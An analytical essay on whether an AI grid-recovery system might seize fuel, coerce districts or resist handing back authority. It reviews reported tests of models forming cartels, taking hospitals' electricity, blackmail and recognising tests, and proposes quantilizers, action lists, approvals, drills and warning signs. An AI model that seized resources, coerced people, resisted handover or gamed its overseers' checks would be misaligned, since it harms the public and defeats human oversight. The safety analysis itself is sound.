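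According to the news site NeuronFeed, the testing company Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 simulated business runs, compared with 4 of 12 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. With so few runs, the increase could be chance. In a separate simulation, Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it as a wholesale customer so that it could control prices. The model was trying to make money, not to survive, and it sought power over others by controlling what they needed. A recovery system that controls electricity and diesel would have a similar opportunity.

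The high rates of 2025 no longer describe the best models, but models still differ greatly, and some still put the task ahead of limits set by other people. A government can't assume that the model it installs will behave like the best one.

### How far the tests are from the invented region

| Test | The model's goal | What it could take or keep | Who could refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECIDE-SIM | Survive for 13 turns | Electricity for hospitals and homes | Nobody |
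| Sugarscape test | None stated | Another agent's energy | Nobody |
| Survival Games | Avoid death and help its owner | Food belonging to simulated people | The simulated people |
| 2026 shutdown tests | Finish a computer task | Its own operation | Its operator |
| Restoring simulated feeders | Reconnect as much weighted load as possible | Nothing outside the grid | Nobody |
| The invented region | Restore electricity before anything else | Fuel, crews and the choice of who gets electricity | Officials, owners and crews |

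Unlike the agents that restore simulated feeders, the agents in the survival simulations have the opportunity to take things from people, but their goal isn't recovery. An agent in DECIDE-SIM that takes from the hospitals is following its main instruction by forbidden means, so the test shows whether a model obeys a ban that conflicts with its goal. It doesn't show whether a model trying to restore a grid would come to value its own survival. It's also unclear whether a recovery goal would make models behave better. They might be less willing to harm a hospital to restore a town's electricity than to save themselves, or more willing because they would have a better excuse.

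The simulations also make taking resources unusually easy or leave few alternatives. In DECIDE-SIM, taking always succeeds and nobody punishes it. The two Sugarscape agents could only share, attack or search for energy that did not exist. The recovery system would risk retaliation if it took diesel, and could usually get it more safely by asking. High rates of taking in these simulations therefore probably exaggerate how often the same models would take resources in a region with owners, police and other ways to get fuel.

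In another respect, the simulations may be too reassuring. DECIDE-SIM tells agents exactly which resource is off limits and why. The bus company's diesel carries no such warning, so a model that obeys a clear ban might still take it because it hasn't been told that the evacuation depends on it. On the other hand, the prompts in all three survival simulations mentioned taking from others, whereas a recovery system might have to come up with the idea itself.

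None of these tests examines how a system might gain authority gradually. Every agent can already take the resource on the first turn, and the survival tests that measured taking from people lasted at most a few simulated days. These experiments don't show whether a model that behaves perfectly in a 13-turn game would act differently after three weeks of approved requests.

Models may also recognise that they are in a test. GPT-4o attacked less often when told it was in a game, and in the blackmail experiment Claude Opus 4 behaved far better when it concluded that the situation was not real. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, found signs of such recognition in 41.1% of samples from a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, at a high reasoning setting. If the same share applied to OpenAI's test of overstepping, which found a rate of zero, the model still did not overstep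 in the other 59% of cases. But a model can suspect a test without showing it. Biyani and colleagues partly avoided the problem by using recordings of real programming work, which outside judges found harder to recognise as tests than tasks from standard benchmarks.

A better experiment would combine the goal and the opportunity. Researchers could have a model restore electricity to a simulated region over 30 days, using diesel that a bus company also needs and dealing with officials who sometimes refuse its requests. On day 20, they could ask the model to hand back its authority. In some runs the engineers would do the work just as well, and in others the handover would delay it. If the model refused only when the handover would cause a delay, that would support the instrumental explanation. Even half a dozen runs would settle little, but about 300 without a refusal would be enough to conclude,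 with 95% confidence, that the model refuses less than 1% of the time under those conditions.

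## Set limits that break the chain and watch for signs of it

Until someone runs an experiment like that, a government should assume that a recovery system might overreach, and should set limits before installing it. No single limit has to be perfect, because the scenario needs all five claims to hold: the goal omits something, more resources and authority help achieve it, the system gains that authority, people are coerced, and nobody stops it in time. In the earlier illustration, where each claim has an 80% chance of holding, lowering any one of them to 20% would reduce the chance that all five hold from 33% to about 8%.

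Limits that fail for the same reason add less protection than you would expect from this arithmetic. For example, tired officials are likely both to approve whatever the system recommends and to renew its mandate.

### Limits on the goal

If the goal is to restore as much load as possible, more diesel always helps. With a fixed target, such as 90 units by day 30, extra diesel and other resources stop helping once the system is sure of success. The drawback is that the remaining districts must wait for a new instruction. Officials can also weaken the motive to hoard fuel as insurance by asking only for a 95% chance of reaching 90 units, since using more fuel to raise the chance to 99% would then not serve the goal.

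But many plans would meet such a target, including seizing every fuel tanker, and the target gives the system no reason to choose a gentler one. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a related objection. A system that only has to meet a minimum might build another system that maximises, because maximising is a very effective way to meet it.

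If the system's goal has an end date, authority is worthless to it after that date, so it has one less reason to resist a handover. But the end date also distorts its earlier work. If the goal counts only load restored by day 30, the system has no reason to order a transformer that would arrive on day 35 or to save diesel past day 30. To prevent this, officials would have to count leftover fuel and repairs under way toward the goal.

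Penalties for side effects address the claim that the goal omits things people need. A penalty for each unit of diesel taken from anyone outside the grid could protect the bus company, but, as in the earlier fuel example, it would have to be larger for a longer job. It would also slow the recovery, because the system would leave unneeded diesel in the tank of a closed cinema's generator.

Officials could instead penalise every change outside the grid, to avoid listing what to protect. But restoring electricity changes almost everything in a region, so they would still have to say which changes were side effects. They would also need a baseline to measure changes against. If they used the region's state on the first day, they would penalise the system when villagers reopened a road by themselves. Comparing the region with what would have happened without the system would require a forecast,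 which the system itself would probably make.

### Choosing among ordinary plans

Marklund and colleagues proved that some limited level of optimisation is safe, but not what that level is. Jessica Taylor's 2016 workshop paper *Quantilizers* proposes a design with an adjustable limit. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary plans, weighted, for example, by how likely a human dispatcher would be to choose each one. It ranks them by expected score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random according to the same weights. No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was before, so

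> expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of an ordinary plan

as long as harm is never negative. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely plans and one of them seizes the buses' diesel, which is a 0.01% chance. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer keeps 100 plans. At worst the seizure is among them, and its chance rises to 1%. A maximiser would choose it every time if it scored highest.

The next table assumes that it does score highest and that the 10,000 plans are spread evenly between 50 and 100 units of restored load.

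| Method | Average restored load | Chance of seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dispatcher | 75 | 0.01% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 87.5 | 0.02% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 97.5 | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 99.75 | 1% |
| Maximiser | 100 | 100% |

Here q = 0.1 looks better, because lowering it to 0.01 gains about two units but makes seizure ten times as likely. If only a handful of ordinary plans were any good, a smaller q would gain much more. According to MIRI, Taylor shows that no other method with the same limit on harm does better. The design also partly answers the objection about building a maximiser. Few dispatchers would hand their job to an unrestrained optimiser, so a quantilizer would rarely do so either.

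A quantilizer still has an incentive to take fuel, but it is unlikely to act on it, and its measured performance is somewhat lower as a result. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) notes that where an agent could earn a high score by corrupting the measurement, quantilizing may sacrifice much of that score and still produce a better true result. It also warns that the strength of such guarantees depends heavily on their assumptions.

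Some of those assumptions look weak after an earthquake. *When to use quantilization* defends the method by arguing that people may forget some failures when they write a goal, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. Officials do requisition fuel and equipment in disasters, as they did in Puerto Rico. If one ordinary plan in 100 seized fuel, the bound for q = 0.01 would be 100%, which gives no protection.

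The guarantee also requires an accurate picture of what ordinary dispatchers do, and developers would probably have to train a model to predict it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar safeguard, in which developers keep a language model close to an earlier version that only predicts text. Cohen and colleagues prove that when the trusted model is only a prediction of how trusted people behave, staying close to it no longer reliably controls an advanced agent. In the third week of a blackout, for example, a predictor trained on hardly any such weeks can't rule out strange behaviour, so it may give seizure a 1% chance when real dispatchers would do it one time in 10,000. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model and found signs that the problem could matter in practice, although the systems of 2024 were too weak to show it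 exactly. They propose a stricter rule, "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers do badly when they make repeated decisions, which is a serious weakness here because the scenario proceeds by small steps. Suppose taking over the fuel depot requires three decisions in a row, and a dispatcher would make each one, given the ones before it, one time in 1,000. The ordinary chance of all three is one in a billion. If the system quantilizes each decision separately with q = 0.01, the chance of each can rise to 10% and the chance of all three to one in 1,000, a million times the ordinary chance. Sampling complete plans would keep the chance of all three to at most one in ten million, but after an earthquake nobody can write a complete plan for the next month.

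### Limits on what the system can do

Quantilizers are still theoretical, but lists of permitted actions already work in experimental restoration software. In Chowdhury and Li's system, ordinary code works out which actions are valid before it calls the language model. The prompt tells the model not to invent lines or generators, and the code rejects any invalid action even if the model ignores that instruction. If an action in the simulation pushes voltage or line loading outside the limits, the software restores the previous state. Operators can't undo a real blackout that way, so testing plans on a copy of the grid matters more in a real control room.

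A list like this prevents the system from acquiring new authority by itself. It also slows the recovery when a useful action, such as borrowing a ship's generator, isn't on the list and an engineer has to arrange it. And the list can fail without the system breaking any rule, because the system can punish the factory's district by reconnecting every other district first.

Officials therefore need a say in who stays without power as well as in what the system does. To guard against coercion, they could require a person's approval for any cut lasting more than 15 minutes and any change to the order of reconnection, while leaving emergency cuts automatic. If there were 40 such decisions a day and each took five minutes, one official would spend three hours and twenty minutes on them, and each district would wait only a few minutes longer.

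Approval fails when reviewers stop checking the recommendations. One way to test for this is to plant mistakes among the recommendations and block them from reaching the grid. An official who catches 12 of 20 planted mistakes is probably missing a good share of the real ones too. Reviewers also need evidence that doesn't come from the system. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from nine security agencies in seven countries, recommends training staff to check an AI's output against other sensors, and even their own senses. If the system reports a damaged line in the factory's district, someone can drive there to check.

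Separating control of fuel from control of switching also makes coercion harder. If a different office runs the fuel inventory and handles requisitions, the system that switches districts on and off doesn't need a record of who refused to hand over generators. But the separation could also leave the switching office without information it needs. In Texas, electricity utilities cut off gas facilities because they didn't know which ones supplied the power plants. The two offices would therefore have to share a list of critical sites, but not a list of people who had refused a request. The separation is much weaker if both offices use the same AI model or if their systems can send each other requests.

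### Mandates, drills and a way to stop

A mandate that lapses gives people a regular chance to stop the system, but officials can easily renew a temporary order, as they did for the Campbell coal plant. The government could make renewal harder by requiring a one-day handover to the engineers first. In the earlier example, crews reconnected 60 megawatts a day with the system's help and 40 without it, so a monthly handover would delay the recovery by about a third of a day each time. The handover would test whether the engineers could still do the work, but not whether the system would give up its authority for good, since it could easily hand over control for a day if it expected to get it back.

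CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It recommends a fallback to manual control or conventional automation, and an emergency plan that covers how to bypass or replace the AI. Drills take little staff time for the protection they provide. If each of the region's 40 trained operators spent five days a year practicing restarting the grid by hand, that would take 200 working days, roughly one full-time job. Drills also weaken the system's reason to refuse a handover. But drills would be of little use if the utility had removed the manual switches, or if operators could see the state of the grid only through the AI.

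An exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, suggests that a government might be unprepared to stop an AI system quickly. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and had 10 to 16 players, who acted as the US president's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

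In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure such as water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents, whose motives were unknown, had spread worldwide and were taking over factories.

Players in every run wanted to shut down the affected machines without shutting down everything, and noted that the government had little ability to do so. They were unsure which infrastructure to disconnect first, or what harm disconnecting it would cause. They asked for a detailed response plan, which they thought nobody had written, and for backup systems that could replace compromised infrastructure. Players also discussed the need for manual backups and shutdown switches, and some thought the switches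 should be physically built into the machines. In one run, players said they would also need communications the AI had not compromised.

The AI in this exercise is a rogue attacker, whereas the government installed the recovery system and has reason to like it. Officials in the invented region would know exactly which system to stop, but they would have trouble agreeing that it had gone wrong, a problem the exercise didn't test. The results are also the opinions of players in a short game, and Smith and colleagues plan further runs to see whether the missing capabilities would help.

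Here too, officials need a way to shut down only part of the system, because removing all of it would prolong the blackout. If they can withdraw its control of fuel and crews while it keeps stabilising the grid, they can act on a much weaker suspicion.

### What the rules require so far

CISA's guidance supports several of these limits. It states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control, and advises operators to limit an AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. It warns that problems can grow before operators notice them. It also recommends setting performance thresholds at which control returns to systems without AI. The invented government would have ignored most of this advice by the fourth day, and legally could have, because the guidance is voluntary.

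Binding rules are less specific. The North American standards require restoration plans and certified coordinators, but they don't limit how much operators can rely on software. New York's order of September 2026 requires utilities to list their uses of AI. Utility Dive reports that they must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the state's regulator will compare with common governance frameworks. The utilities' answers were due in mid-November.

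The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in supplying electricity. Developers and users of high-risk systems will have to meet requirements that include human oversight and record-keeping. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes electricity supply, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same date.

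An earthquake in Europe next spring would therefore come before the duties applied. Some systems would be exempt for a time even after that. Cooley explains that a model lawfully on the market before the deadline can stay there without new obligations if its design doesn't change materially, and lists 2 August 2030 as the deadline for systems intended for public authorities. The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. An AI function that only assists users or improves performance is not automatically high-risk, provided its failure wouldn't endanger health or safety. A supplier would find it hard to argue that a system that only ranks repairs after a regional blackout meets that condition, since a bad ranking could leave a hospital without power.

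### Records and warning signs

Before the system has harmed anyone, officials can look for signs that it is gaining more control than they intended. They need records to do this, which utilities may not have. One expert told Wilden in October 2026 that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why, though this is only one person's judgement.

CISA recommends keeping timestamped logs of an AI's inputs and outputs under an identity distinct from those of human users and other machines. For the recovery system, the log should also show who approved each action and how long they took to decide, and it should be stored where the system can't edit it. A record of what the system read and did is more useful evidence than its own explanation.

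| Sign | What to count | Harmless explanation | A cheap check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for wider authority | New permissions requested each week, including repeats of refused requests | The work has reached a new stage. | Refuse a request that can safely wait, and see whether the system looks for another route. |
| Reserves that grow after needs are met | Days of supply in storage | Officials fear an aftershock. | Ask the system to release half. |
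| Renewed mandates | Renewals, and how often the stated reason changes | Some districts are still dark. | Hand control to the engineers for a day. |
| Overrides that fall out of use | The share of recommendations that officials reject | The system has improved. | Plant mistakes and count how many officials catch. |

Measuring only the total fuel in the tanks can miss a growing reserve. Suppose the region holds 900 units of diesel and burns 100 a day, which is nine days' supply. As gas plants come back online, daily use falls to 40 units. If the system still holds 900 units, it now has more than 22 days' supply, although it hasn't requested any more fuel.

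A fall in overrides is similarly ambiguous. If officials used to reject 6 of 200 recommendations and now reject 3 of 1,200, the rate has dropped from 3% to 0.25%. Either the system makes far fewer mistakes or the officials have stopped finding them, and the only way to tell is to check whether they still catch the planted mistakes.

Most alarms will be false if real overreach is rare. Suppose one recovery system in 100 is gaining control that nobody intended, and each warning sign appears in 80% of those cases and 10% of the others. After one sign, the chance of a real problem is about 7%. If the signs are independent, the chance rises to 39% after two and 84% after three. They often won't be independent, because a long emergency alone can produce larger reserves, more renewals and more requests.

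One sign therefore justifies a quick check, but not removing the system. Refusing one of the system's requests is probably the most informative check, because a system that isn't seeking power should accept the refusal. If it instead asks a different official, or reports a shortage that the depot's own staff can't find, the government should take back control of fuel and crews that day and leave the system in control of switching until the engineers are ready to take over.
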